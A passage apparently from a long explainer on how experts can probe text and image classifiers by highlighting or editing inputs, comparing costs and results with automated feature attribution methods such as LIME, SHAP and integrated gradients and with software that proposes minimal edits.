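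Making the list of concepts took another 15 minutes on average, so concept highlighting becomes quicker than perturbation only after about 12 reviews. After that, it saves more than a minute per review.

### Whether highlighting is more stressful

Park and colleagues then had 88 crowd workers each use one method on ten reviews, at $0.50 per review, and rate the experience. They concluded that highlighting was "more mentally demanding, harder to accomplish and more stressful" than the other methods.

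Only the part about stress has much support. Stress ratings differed across the five methods with a p-value of 0.04, so differences at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the methods were equally stressful. The p-value was 0.09 for difficulty and 0.72 for mental demand, so there is no sign that mental demand differed. But stress was one of four questions, and a standard correction for asking four would raise its p-value well above the usual 5% cut-off.

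The direct comparison favours perturbation more clearly. Highlighters reported more stress than people who edited (p = 0.002), but they also felt more successful than people who shortened reviews or annotated concepts. An organizer who expects experts to find editing a burden can be somewhat reassured by this, but shouldn't promise them that it will be easier.

### What the data scientists could use

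The seven data scientists had 4 to 20 years' experience building models with experts. Park and colleagues asked them to assume they knew nothing about restaurants. They liked concept annotation best because it showed how reviews express each part of the subject. Perturbation tied for second with concept highlighting, well ahead of plain highlighting.

These rankings reflect what the data scientists expected to find useful after seeing some examples. They didn't build anything with the material, and they pointed out that ten reviews were too few to train a model. One also worried that experts would do a difficult task badly, which would make the results noisier.

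Park and colleagues built a set of rules from each method's ten reviews and tested each set on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. When a participant changed "delicious burgers" to "disgusting burgers", the rules gained an example of praise and one of criticism. In the results below, precision is the share of the rules' labels that were correct, and recall is the share of the positive or negative reviews that the rules found.

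| Method | Positive: precision | Positive: recall | Negative: precision | Negative: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 0.641 | 0.886 | 0.968 | 0.030 |
| Shortening | 0.775 | 0.069 | 0.857 | 0.030 |
| Perturbation | 0.768 | 0.076 | 0.891 | 0.041 |
| Concept highlighting | 0.735 | 0.219 | 0.836 | 0.102 |
| Concept annotation | 0.723 | 0.245 | 0.806 | 0.112 |

The rules from perturbation gave only about 145 labels for the 2,000 reviews. Of these, 117 were correct, which is respectable accuracy for ten examples. The rules from highlighting gave about 1,410 labels, of which 916 were correct. Many of the correct labels came from calling almost everything positive, including about half of the negative reviews. People had highlighted general words of praise such as "amazing", but their negative highlights were often specific, such as "small quantities", and rarely matched another review.

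Park and colleagues say that the other methods outperformed highlighting, which is true on the measure they considered most meaningful, the balance between the two classes. Recall for positive and negative reviews differed by 0.856 with highlighting and by only 0.035 with perturbation. Park and colleagues argue that similar performance on both classes suggests that a model has begun to learn the whole task. However, rules that find very little will always have a small gap, because recall is close to zero for both classes.

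Perturbation did worse on other measures. Its average F1 over the two classes, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.11, compared with 0.28 for concept annotation and 0.40 for highlighting. Even highlighting scored only slightly better than a program that labels every review positive, which would average 0.33.

The comparison was also uneven because the highlighted words went into a simple keyword search, while the other methods' output went into a program that could recognize patterns such as "food is good" and "good food". Some of the difference between highlighting and perturbation must come from the programs, but the results don't measure how much.

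### Longer texts and harder edits

Restaurant reviews are short, and longer texts take more time to edit. In pilot studies by Kaushik and colleagues, crowd workers took about five minutes to revise a film review and four to revise one sentence in a pair. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision, or about $7.80 an hour at five minutes each, and $0.15 for each check of a new label. The whole study cost $10,778.14. These are 2019 prices for crowd workers, and a lawyer would cost far more.

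Experts took one to three minutes per edit for most of the contrast sets, but times varied widely. Gardner and colleagues report about 30 seconds to change a sentence describing two photographs and two minutes to replace a photograph. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking 588 edited film reviews, or seven minutes each. Each edit to the grammar examples took 10 to 15 minutes because few sentences could be changed in the right way and the editor then had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

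Checking can take more total time than editing. For the dataset about arguments and claims, one person took a minute to reverse a claim, and two others each took a minute to judge the new label. When a session relies on a second lawyer, the time estimate should include that lawyer's time.

Edits can also fail, and these averages mostly describe people who only had to satisfy another reader. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) recorded averages of 13 to 44 minutes per successful edit when success depended on a classifier's response (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*).

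Highlighting also slows down on long texts. For *ERASER* (2019), a collection of texts with the supporting evidence marked, people took 5 minutes on average per film review and 21 minutes per passage of 800 to 1,500 tokens. Medical professionals took 31 minutes per article, and each article cost $13. The annotators had to mark all the relevant evidence, which is more work than picking out a few telling words. Highlighting a film review this thoroughly took about as long as revising one in Kaushik and colleagues' pilots, although the reviews came from different collections. The large time saving in Ziva may not carry over to tasks that require complete highlights.

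### Whether an edit is cheaper than a new example

Edited instances with confirmed labels can also serve as training data for a classifier, which may recover some of the cost of a session. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) asked when editing existing examples for training is a better use of money than writing new ones. Crowd workers edited yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, trying to reverse the answer by adding or removing at most about four words. The researchers then trained models on different mixtures of original and edited questions.

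Suppose a new question costs 1 unit, an edit costs *r*, and each original question comes with *c* − 1 edits. A budget *b* then pays for

C = b / (1 + (c − 1)r)

groups of questions. With a budget of 1,500 units, three edits per original and *r* at one third, this gives 750 groups, or 3,000 questions instead of 1,500. Khashabi and colleagues found that edits were the better purchase when *r* was 0.6 or lower. When edits cost as much as new questions, the resulting models were still competitive.

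Their estimate that *r* is about one third is much less certain, because they paid $0.20 per edited question but guessed that a new one would typically cost $0.60.

Editing existing text may take as long as writing from scratch. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had professional annotators read a sentence and produce three more: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. Some annotators started with empty boxes and others with text to edit. Either way, they took three to four minutes per set, although the researchers had expected editing to be faster. Annotators could delete the supplied text and start again, so a strict limit on changes might give a different result, but such a limit could also slow the task.

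Having annotators start with a copy of the original sentence improved the data by largely removing the usual association between negative words and contradictions. But models trained on the edited data were no better at other language tasks than models trained on sentences written from scratch, and were usually somewhat worse. An expert's edits are worth adding to the training data, but that alone is not a good reason to run a session.

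### A budget for one hour a week

One interviewee had an hour a week with an expert. At the speeds in the lab study, an expert could annotate about 34 short reviews in that time by perturbation, or about 92 by highlighting.

Expert time is expensive. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) gives typical billing rates of $500 to $900 an hour at large American law firms. AI projects can pay less. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. The table applies the $400 rate to all the times above, regardless of who did the original work.

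| Task | Time each | Number per hour | Cost each at $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight a short review | 39 seconds | 92 | $4 |
| Edit a short review | 107 seconds | 34 | $12 |
| Edit a film review | 5 minutes | 12 | $33 |
| Edit a sentence to change its grammatical structure | 10–15 minutes | 4–6 | $67–$100 |
| Highlight a medical article | 31 minutes | 2 | $207 |
| Review an average contract in CUAD | 1.5–3 hours | Less than 1 | $600–$1,200 |

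The last row assumes an average contract length of 18 pages and 5 to 10 minutes per page, the figure Hendrycks and colleagues use. Their reviewers were looking for 41 kinds of clause, so a search for one kind would be faster. It would still be a poor use of the expert's hour, because the text relevant to any one kind is only about 0.25% of a contract, or a couple of lines. The data scientist or a junior colleague should find the clauses beforehand. If the classifier normally takes the whole contract as input, the data scientist can put each edited clause back into the full text before running the classifier.

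Even for short texts, 34 reviews an hour is optimistic for a session with a classifier, because it allows only one edit per review and no discussion. If the expert needs three attempts at each review, each taking the full 107 seconds, and then discusses the result for two minutes, an hour is enough for about eight reviews, at roughly $50 each. Later attempts should be quicker because the expert has already read the text, but undoing changes and trying control edits will offset some of the time saved.

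### When the extra time is worth paying for

Highlighting is better value when there is no classifier yet and the data scientist mainly needs to learn a subject's vocabulary. It costs even less if the expert is already labelling texts. *ER-Test* (2022) paid crowd workers $0.25 to label a text and $0.35 to label and highlight it, but based these rates on rough estimates of the time involved.

Perturbation is worth the extra effort when the goal is to learn how an existing classifier will respond to a change in wording. A lawyer could highlight "shall" in 92 clauses without revealing that the classifier mishandles "is required to". Carefully editing eight clauses would be more likely to expose the problem, if the lawyer tries that wording.

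The expert can also split the available time between highlighting and editing. In the first week, the expert highlights 92 short texts. Before the next meeting, the data scientist deletes the highlighted words and runs the classifier again. If a text's label doesn't change, the classifier may be relying on something the expert didn't mark, so the second week's edits should start with those texts. Deletion can leave broken sentences, so this test is only a way to choose which texts to edit first.

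Making one edit takes an expert 68 seconds longer than making one set of highlights, which adds about $7.60 at $400 an hour. That is hard to justify for a tool that sorts restaurant reviews, but it is a small expense for a classifier that determines which contract clauses a lawyer will never read.

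## How it compares with automated feature attribution

Feature attribution takes almost none of an expert's time. Software gives each part of an instance a score for its contribution to the classifier's output and can work through thousands of contract clauses overnight. It usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with the highest-scoring words or pixels in the strongest colours. The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and gradients, and each defines a contribution differently.

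### How the methods work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the classifier around one instance with a much simpler model:

1. It divides the instance into parts, such as words or patches of an image.
2. It makes many copies with random parts removed and runs the classifier on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of the parts to the classifier's outputs and reports the weights as scores.

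The scores are the values β₁ to βₙ that minimize

Σ π(s) [f(s) − (β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ)]² + Ω(β)

The sum runs over the copies. For each copy s, sⱼ is 1 if part j is still there and 0 if it isn't, f(s) is the classifier's output, and π(s) is the copy's weight. Ω is a penalty that keeps the imitation simple.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members and the classifier's output is the winnings. The calculation starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes when feature j goes in. It does this for every possible order and takes the average:

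φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^n combinations of features, more than a billion for a 30-word clause. SHAP, the best-known software for calculating these values, usually estimates them from a sample.

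Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly, such as a neural network. The gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ measures how fast the output f changes when feature xⱼ changes slightly. A network converts each word into a list of numbers, so the software must combine many gradients into one score per word. When the output is close to its maximum, small changes to the input hardly affect it, so even decisive features get low scores. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call this saturation problem a significant drawback.

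Integrated gradients reduce the problem by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline b, such as a blank image, to the instance x:

(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the instance. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both "complete". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines this to mean that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the instance and the baseline. If there are several baseline examples, the baseline output is their average.

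### Scores for the lease clause

The three-feature lease classifier is small enough to score by hand. It starts at −1.5, then adds 2 for "shall", 1 for a deadline and 1 for a template header. The example clause has all three features and scores 2.5, while the baseline clause has none and scores −1.5. The Shapley values for the classifier's score are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to the difference between the two clauses' scores.

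For the label, an obligation counts as 1 and a permission as 0. In each order, one feature changes the label and gets all the credit:

| Order in which the features go in | Feature that changes the label to obligation |
|---|---|
| "shall", deadline, header | "shall" |
| "shall", header, deadline | "shall" |
| deadline, "shall", header | "shall" |
| header, "shall", deadline | "shall" |
| deadline, header, "shall" | header |
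| header, deadline, "shall" | deadline |

The Shapley values for the label are therefore 2/3 for "shall" and 1/6 each for the deadline and the header. Deleting one feature at a time would give all three a value of zero, because no single deletion changes the label. The Shapley values reveal the header's effect because they include an order in which the header is added before "shall". A lawyer who stopped after finding the flip set {"shall", deadline} would have missed the header.

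However, these values do not show which changes would flip the label. If the threshold is raised from 0 to 1, deleting "shall" alone flips the label, but the Shapley values remain 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the label and 2, 1 and 1 for the score. A lawyer could therefore tell the two versions of the classifier apart with one edit, while someone who saw only the attribution could not.

The scores also depend on the method. The table shows them as percentage-point changes in the probability that the clause is an obligation. That probability is 92% with all three features and 18% with none.

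| Method | "shall" | Deadline | Header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one feature at a time | 30.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Gradient | 14.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.1 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Shapley values | 39.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| LIME, with all eight versions weighted equally | 40.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

Every method ranks "shall" first and detects the header. But single deletions give "shall" nearly three times the attribution of the header, while gradients give it only twice as much. The gradients are low because of saturation. In a clause whose only feature is "shall", the probability is 62% and the gradient for "shall" is 47 points, more than three times its value in this clause. The word adds 2 to the classifier's score in both clauses, so comparing their gradient heatmaps would be misleading.

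### Practical differences

Attribution covers more of each clause than an expert is likely to. The software scores the header automatically, while a lawyer has to think of deleting it. But a heatmap covers only the wording already in the clause. If the clause is "The tenant shall pay the rent", somebody has to supply new wording to discover that the classifier mishandles "is required to", or that adding "may" would flip the label.

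Attribution is usually much faster than expert editing, though the methods vary in how often they run the model. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients took 20 steps per example and LIME used 100 altered copies. SHAP combined 500 sets of features with 100 training examples, which could mean 50,000 runs for one example, while an hour with an expert may need only a few dozen. Running the model 50,000 times is manageable for a small network but expensive for a classifier built on a language model billed per call. Gradient methods also need access to the model's internals, which companies selling a classifier as an online service rarely provide.

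Automated attribution is easier to repeat than expert editing. With the same model, baseline and settings, gradients and integrated gradients should be the same every time. LIME and sampled Shapley values vary a little because they use random samples, but a data scientist can fix the random seed or take more samples. Experts vary far more, and the two people who revised each film review for Kaushik and colleagues mostly changed different words. Once an expert has made an edit, though, anyone can rerun the classifier on the edited input.

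The two approaches also describe the classifier in different terms. Attribution software scores the units it is given, typically words, pixels or measurements. It could score "a deadline is stated" in the lease example only because somebody had defined that feature and knew how to write the clause without it. A lawyer could therefore combine the methods by naming three or four features and writing a grammatical version of the clause for every combination of them. The software would then calculate exact Shapley values from the classifier's outputs. Three features need eight versions, including the original, and four need 16.

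Attribution also needs a baseline, and a poor choice can hide a feature. Suppose the data scientist compares the example clause with the earlier sample of 20 clauses instead of an empty clause. Each feature appears in 17 of them, so the Shapley values for the score fall from 2, 1 and 1 to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. If all 20 clauses had the header, the header's value would be zero, even though deleting it would still lower the score by a point. Bilodeau and colleagues tried two baselines for integrated gradients, one with every feature at its average and one with every feature at its minimum. The average baseline generally did worse, but they say there is no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model. An expert makes a similar choice when picking a replacement for "shall", but others can see the replacement in the log and question it.

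Interactions are difficult for any method that gives each feature one number. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' example from earlier, the score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the answer is yes when the score is at least 1. The Shapley values for the score are 6, 6 and 10, because each feature gets half of every interaction it takes part in. A₃ has the highest value, but the answer never depends on it. The Shapley values for the answer are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features together, and a minimal flip set is one way to find such a group.

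### Unstable scores

Attribution scores can change a lot when the input barely changes. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs that a neural network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered the value of every pixel slightly. The network gave the same labels with about the same confidence, but on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

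Deliberate changes had a larger effect. In one photograph of a truck, changes too small to notice moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, but the network still labelled the picture a truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. A gradient describes how the network responds at one exact point, and the network does respond differently at two nearly identical points. With a purely linear score, as in the lease classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so this can't happen. The practical danger is treating one heatmap as a description of how the network handles similar pictures. A data scientist can check for this by adding a little noise to the instance and scoring it again. The result of an expert's flip may also apply only to the instance that was edited.

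### Scores that point the wrong way

Even a stable score can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its output is 0.75x² − x. The output is −0.25 for an instance with x = 1 and 0 for a baseline with x = 0, so any complete method must give x a score of −0.25. Yet the slope at x = 1 is +0.5, so a small increase in x raises the output. The score is negative because it measures the total change from the baseline, and the output falls until x = 2/3 before it starts to rise.

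Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this problem for methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up a separate term for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own term. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, scores from these methods cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing about how the output responds to a small change in a feature. To prove this, they constructed two models that behave in opposite ways near the instance but receive the same score. This is possible because the scores also depend on how each model behaves far from the instance, near the baseline.

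A worst-case proof doesn't show how often this happens, so they also trained and tested ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each feature they examined, they asked whether raising it would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

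The theorem applies to features that can take many values, such as an income or the width of a heartbeat. It does not cover the template header, which is either present or absent, and the Shapley values for the lease clause correctly show that the header contributes. The theorem is a much greater concern for a lender who uses SHAP to tell applicants whether a higher income would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to change the input many times and run the model on each version. Suppose the output can change by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. The chance that n random tries will detect this is at least

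1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a 1% change in the output, a 5% change in the feature and a maximum slope of 1, five tries give a 92% chance for one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten features that can all change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark.

Instance perturbation follows the same principle but requires far fewer runs of the classifier. An expert can manage with a dozen edits only by ruling out nearly all other possible edits in advance.

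### Finding a spurious feature nobody suspects

The evidence is mixed on whether attribution helps with features the expert would overlook, which is where it should help most. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on spurious signals planted in the data. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know what the signal was. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap that highlights the background doesn't show that the model relies on the blur. Attribution also falsely indicated that some models relied on a spurious signal.

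*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also notes that researchers have no generally agreed way to compare explanation methods, so part of the disagreement may come from how they measure success.

The most recent test is less encouraging. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers on nine versions of five datasets, each with a known spurious feature. One classifier had to distinguish smiling faces, which usually had a bolder watermark, from unsmiling ones. Another had to recognize cancer in tissue images whose tint depended on the hospital they came from. In eight of the nine versions, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images in at least one class.

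Delzer and Bender looked for spurious features with SpRAy, which makes a heatmap for every image and then groups similar heatmaps. In principle, images that the classifier labels for a bad reason should end up in their own group. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on simple pictures of squares, where the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. But Delzer and Bender could not get usable groups for four of the nine dataset versions, including both versions of a dataset in which a person's gender was a misleading clue to whether they had blond hair.

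Although the researchers knew what they were looking for, they still had to try many settings and pick out most of the groups by eye. Someone without that knowledge would probably do worse. SpRAy sometimes found patterns that nobody had planted. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar covering part of the picture, and it often grouped faces by background colour. Both may have been real spurious features, but they distracted from the planted ones.

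Single heatmaps were sometimes clearer. On the smile classifier's images, they visibly highlighted the watermark, which is easy to recognize as irrelevant, so anyone who looked at a few would have become suspicious. A tint, however, covers the whole image, including the cells that a pathologist would want the classifier to use. A heatmap that highlighted those cells would not show whether their colour or their shape mattered, but changing the tint and running the classifier again would.

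Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of repairing the classifiers. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which relies on altered images instead of heatmaps. Software changes each image until the classifier's label flips, and a teacher then says whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. The main measure was average accuracy across four groups of images, one for each combination of the correct label and the spurious feature. CFKD came first on six of the nine versions. On one version of the squares it raised accuracy from 51% to 94.5%, but on one version of the tissue images it made no difference.

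This is encouraging but indirect evidence for any method that compares a classifier's label with an expert's. The teacher was another neural network, trained on balanced data, and human experts would make different mistakes. The comparison measured how well each method repaired a classifier, not whether a person could name the spurious feature. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so replication by an independent group would be valuable.

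### Trials with people

The heartbeat study, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, comes closest to a direct comparison. Its 14 participants, 11 physicians and three medical students, judged 12 heartbeats with each of three displays. The model was wrong about four of each 12. One display showed the prediction, its probability, and the parts of the trace with the highest LIME scores. Another showed the 50 most similar beats in the training data and their labels. The third combined those similar beats with the input editor.

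| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Similar beats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar beats and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the LIME display, participants agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The numbers are small and varied a lot between people, so the difference may be due to chance. But the highlights clearly didn't help much, and seven participants using this display persuaded themselves to abandon a correct first impression.

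The participants' comments suggest a reason. Several couldn't tell which property of a highlighted section mattered. One asked, "is it looking at the height of this, is it looking at width?" LIME's output didn't show this, because LIME scored sections of the trace and not their shape. With the editor, participants could test height and width separately by amplifying a section to change its height or stretching it to change its width.

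Six participants used the editor to make several small changes and see whether the prediction was stable. One of them saw the prediction for a beat switch quickly from an abnormal type to normal and began to doubt that the model could distinguish the two. The doubt was reasonable, because the model correctly classified only 70.5% of beats of that abnormal type, compared with 98.3% of all beats.

The study cannot isolate the editor's effect, because participants always used the editor last, after practising with the other two displays, and always saw it with the similar beats. The improvement over LIME appeared as soon as participants could see similar beats, so the similar beats probably caused most of it.

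A trial with a bird classifier also found no clear benefit from interaction. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to judge whether the classifier had correctly identified the bird in a photograph. Most were graduate students in machine learning rather than bird experts, though the researchers call them expert users. Everyone saw the most similar training photographs, with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, participants could also choose which patches of the photograph the classifier should use, then see its new prediction. Over 1,400 decisions, average accuracy was 73.6% with this option and 72.7% without it, a difference that was not significant.

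The results depended on how the classifier responded when participants changed the patches. If the classifier had been right and did not change its answer, participants accepted the prediction 91% of the time. If it had been wrong and did not change its answer, they rejected the prediction only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When their changes led the classifier to the right species, they rejected the original prediction 65% of the time. A prediction that stays the same after several changes seems more trustworthy, even when it is wrong. Similarly, a lawyer in an editing session could make five harmless edits, see the same label each time, and start to believe a label that was wrong from the start.

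The bird trial is only a partial test of instance perturbation. Participants changed which part of the photograph the classifier used but did not edit the photograph, so they could not find out whether a red beak mattered by making it yellow. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that most of the birds were already large and well centred, which left little to gain from redirecting the classifier. In both trials, the researchers measured how well people judged individual predictions rather than how well they could identify the features a model relied on, which is the main purpose of an editing session.

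### When an expert rejects the explanation

A lawyer who sees the template header highlighted may object that it has nothing to do with whether a clause is an obligation. That is legally correct, but the attribution is still accurate because the classifier does rely on the header. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An expert who knows nothing about the model can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

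Experts' agreement with an attribution is weak evidence that it shows what the classifier relies on. Most lawyers would agree with software that highlighted "shall" in every clause, even if it had never run the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences, since people have no reason to question it.

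This matters for the human rights study by Namazov and colleagues, in which a legal expert rejected most of the text that two techniques extracted to explain a model's predictions. Namazov and colleagues also measured faithfulness, using versions of the two tests that Carton and colleagues ran on human highlights. Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident when given only the extracted text, and comprehensiveness is high if it loses confidence when that text is removed. Both scores account for how the model responds to a blank document, and higher is better.

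| Source of the text | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases in which the expert found it neither supportive nor sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |
| ISR, which picks among several attribution methods | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC, which searches for the best text directly | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the highest scores of the techniques tested, but the expert still rejected most of the text it highlighted. One explanation is that the model really was relying on fragments of text that mean little to a lawyer. This is possible because the model was trained on only about 3,000 cases and had an F1 score of 0.77.

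Another explanation is that the measurements favor MaRC. It searches for text that is sufficient and comprehensive, so it should do well on tests of those two properties. The tests also run the model on documents full of gaps, which may make it behave oddly. In a different test, Namazov and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the model, and neither MaRC nor ISR came first.

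Some of the disagreement was about readability. The expert saw the extracted text without the rest of the case, and much of it was fragments such as "stated that, based". The researchers had set ISR to return unbroken stretches of at least five tokens, which often began or ended mid-sentence. A second lawyer, who chose text by hand, picked 91 passages, each a whole paragraph or a long part of one. MaRC extracted 168 passages, which were longer in total. If the software had returned complete sentences, the expert might have objected to fewer passages, even if the model was using the same words.

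The study covered only ten cases because the experts' work cost thousands of euros. Namazov and colleagues tried replacing the expert with three language models, but the best agreement on whether the text was sufficient was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few documents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But even a perfect substitute for the expert would measure only plausibility.

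Editing can test faithfulness more directly. Some of ISR's fragments contained little more than parts of dates. A lawyer who suspects that the model is using dates can change them throughout a case in a way that makes no legal difference, leave the sentences otherwise intact, and run the model again. If the predicted violation disappears, the model was relying on the dates, even if that seems implausible. If the prediction stays the same, other text may have been enough to support it, so the lawyer should try the same change in a case where the model is less confident.

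## Edits proposed by software and judged by experts

Software can edit a human rights case, for example by changing every date, then run the classifier on each version and show a lawyer the ones that flip the label. The lawyer identifies what changed and judges whether it should have mattered. This leaves the lawyer with the work that needs expertise, and the software can try edits a lawyer would never think of.

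### Searching for a small change

Most search methods balance two aims: the edited instance should get the target label, and it should stay close to the original. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, express this as finding the edited instance x that minimizes

L(f(x), y*) + λ d(x, x₀) + Ω(x, x₀)

Here f is the classifier, x₀ is the original instance and y* is the target label. L measures how far the target label's probability is below the leading label's, and it is zero when the target label leads or ties. d is the distance from the original, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. Ω is an optional penalty for changes that make little sense together.

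Suppose software searches for a way to turn the example lease clause, which contains "shall", a deadline and a template header, into a permission. The software counts each deleted feature as a distance of 1 and leaves out Ω.

| Edit | L | Total with λ = 0.1 | Total with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Remove "shall" | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Remove "shall" and the header | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

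With λ at 0.1, removing "shall" and the header gives the lowest total and flips the label. (Removing "shall" and the deadline gives the same total.) With λ at 0.3, removing "shall" alone gives the lowest total, but the clause is still labeled an obligation. A search can therefore end with an edit that doesn't flip the label, so its result needs the same check as a person's edit.

Kuriabov and colleagues designed a version of Ω that penalizes changing related features together less than changing unrelated ones. In tables of numbers, related features are strongly correlated ones. In images, the penalty is lower for changing pixels that are close together or near the outline of an object. After the search, the software reverses any tiny remaining changes. For images, it reruns the classifier as it does this to make sure the label stays flipped.

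The correlation penalty greatly reduced the number of changes. In one dataset, which describes each handwritten digit with 64 numbers, a search that considered only the label and the straight-line distance typically changed 55 of them, while the version with the penalty changed about three. An existing approach that also penalizes the number of changes changed about four, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on the new penalty. Kuriabov and colleagues also report more coherent edits, but they measured coherence with the same correlations that the penalty uses, which favours their method.

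One example shows why an expert is still necessary. A classifier gave an insurance customer a 43% chance of buying a policy, and the software raised this to 50% by changing three features: the customer's relationship status, an attribute related to an insurance brand, and contributions to a trailer policy. The rival approach changed eight features. Three changes are easier to read than eight, but these three features came from different groups of correlated features, and someone who knows insurance would have to judge whether they are related.

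### How MiCE edits text

Software can change a number slightly and check whether the score improves, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word such as "shall". *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a method, MiCE, that instead hides words and has a language model fill the gaps.

The language model, called the editor, first needs training. Software hides the words with the largest gradients, meaning those to which the classifier's score is most sensitive, and the editor learns to restore them from the remaining text and its label. To turn a positive film review negative, MiCE then works as follows:

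1. It puts the target label, "negative", in front of the review.
2. It hides some of the words with the largest gradients, up to 55% of the text.
3. The editor refills the gaps in 15 different ways.
4. The classifier labels all 15 versions.
5. MiCE repeats steps 2 to 4, hiding fewer words if a version flipped the label and more if none did, until it has tried four different amounts.
6. If nothing has worked, it keeps the three most promising versions and edits those, for up to three rounds in total.

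MiCE flipped the labels of all 5,000 film reviews, changing an average of 17% of the words. On multiple-choice reading questions, which were harder, it flipped 91.5% of the labels and changed a third of the words. Edits to film reviews were about twice as large when neither training nor editing used the target label.

One MiCE edit changed "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of a review and left almost all of its praise intact. The classifier's prediction switched to negative, though most readers would still call the review positive. To see whether this case was isolated, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review and counted which words MiCE removed or inserted unusually often. Ratings were near the top of the lists. MiCE tended to remove low ratings and insert high ones when the target was positive, and to do the reverse when it was negative. An expert could have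 thought of changing a rating, but would have needed far longer to establish the pattern across hundreds of reviews.

People and software still find different edits that change a classifier's prediction. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with the human edits in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, using 76 reviews where the human edit had also flipped the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the person had changed. Either set of edits alone would have given an incomplete account of what the classifier responds to.

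MiCE's edits are not strictly minimal either. Ross and colleagues say they could not check whether part of an edit would have been enough because that required too much computation, so the expert or the software still has to check by undoing the changes separately.

### Edits that don't aim for a flip

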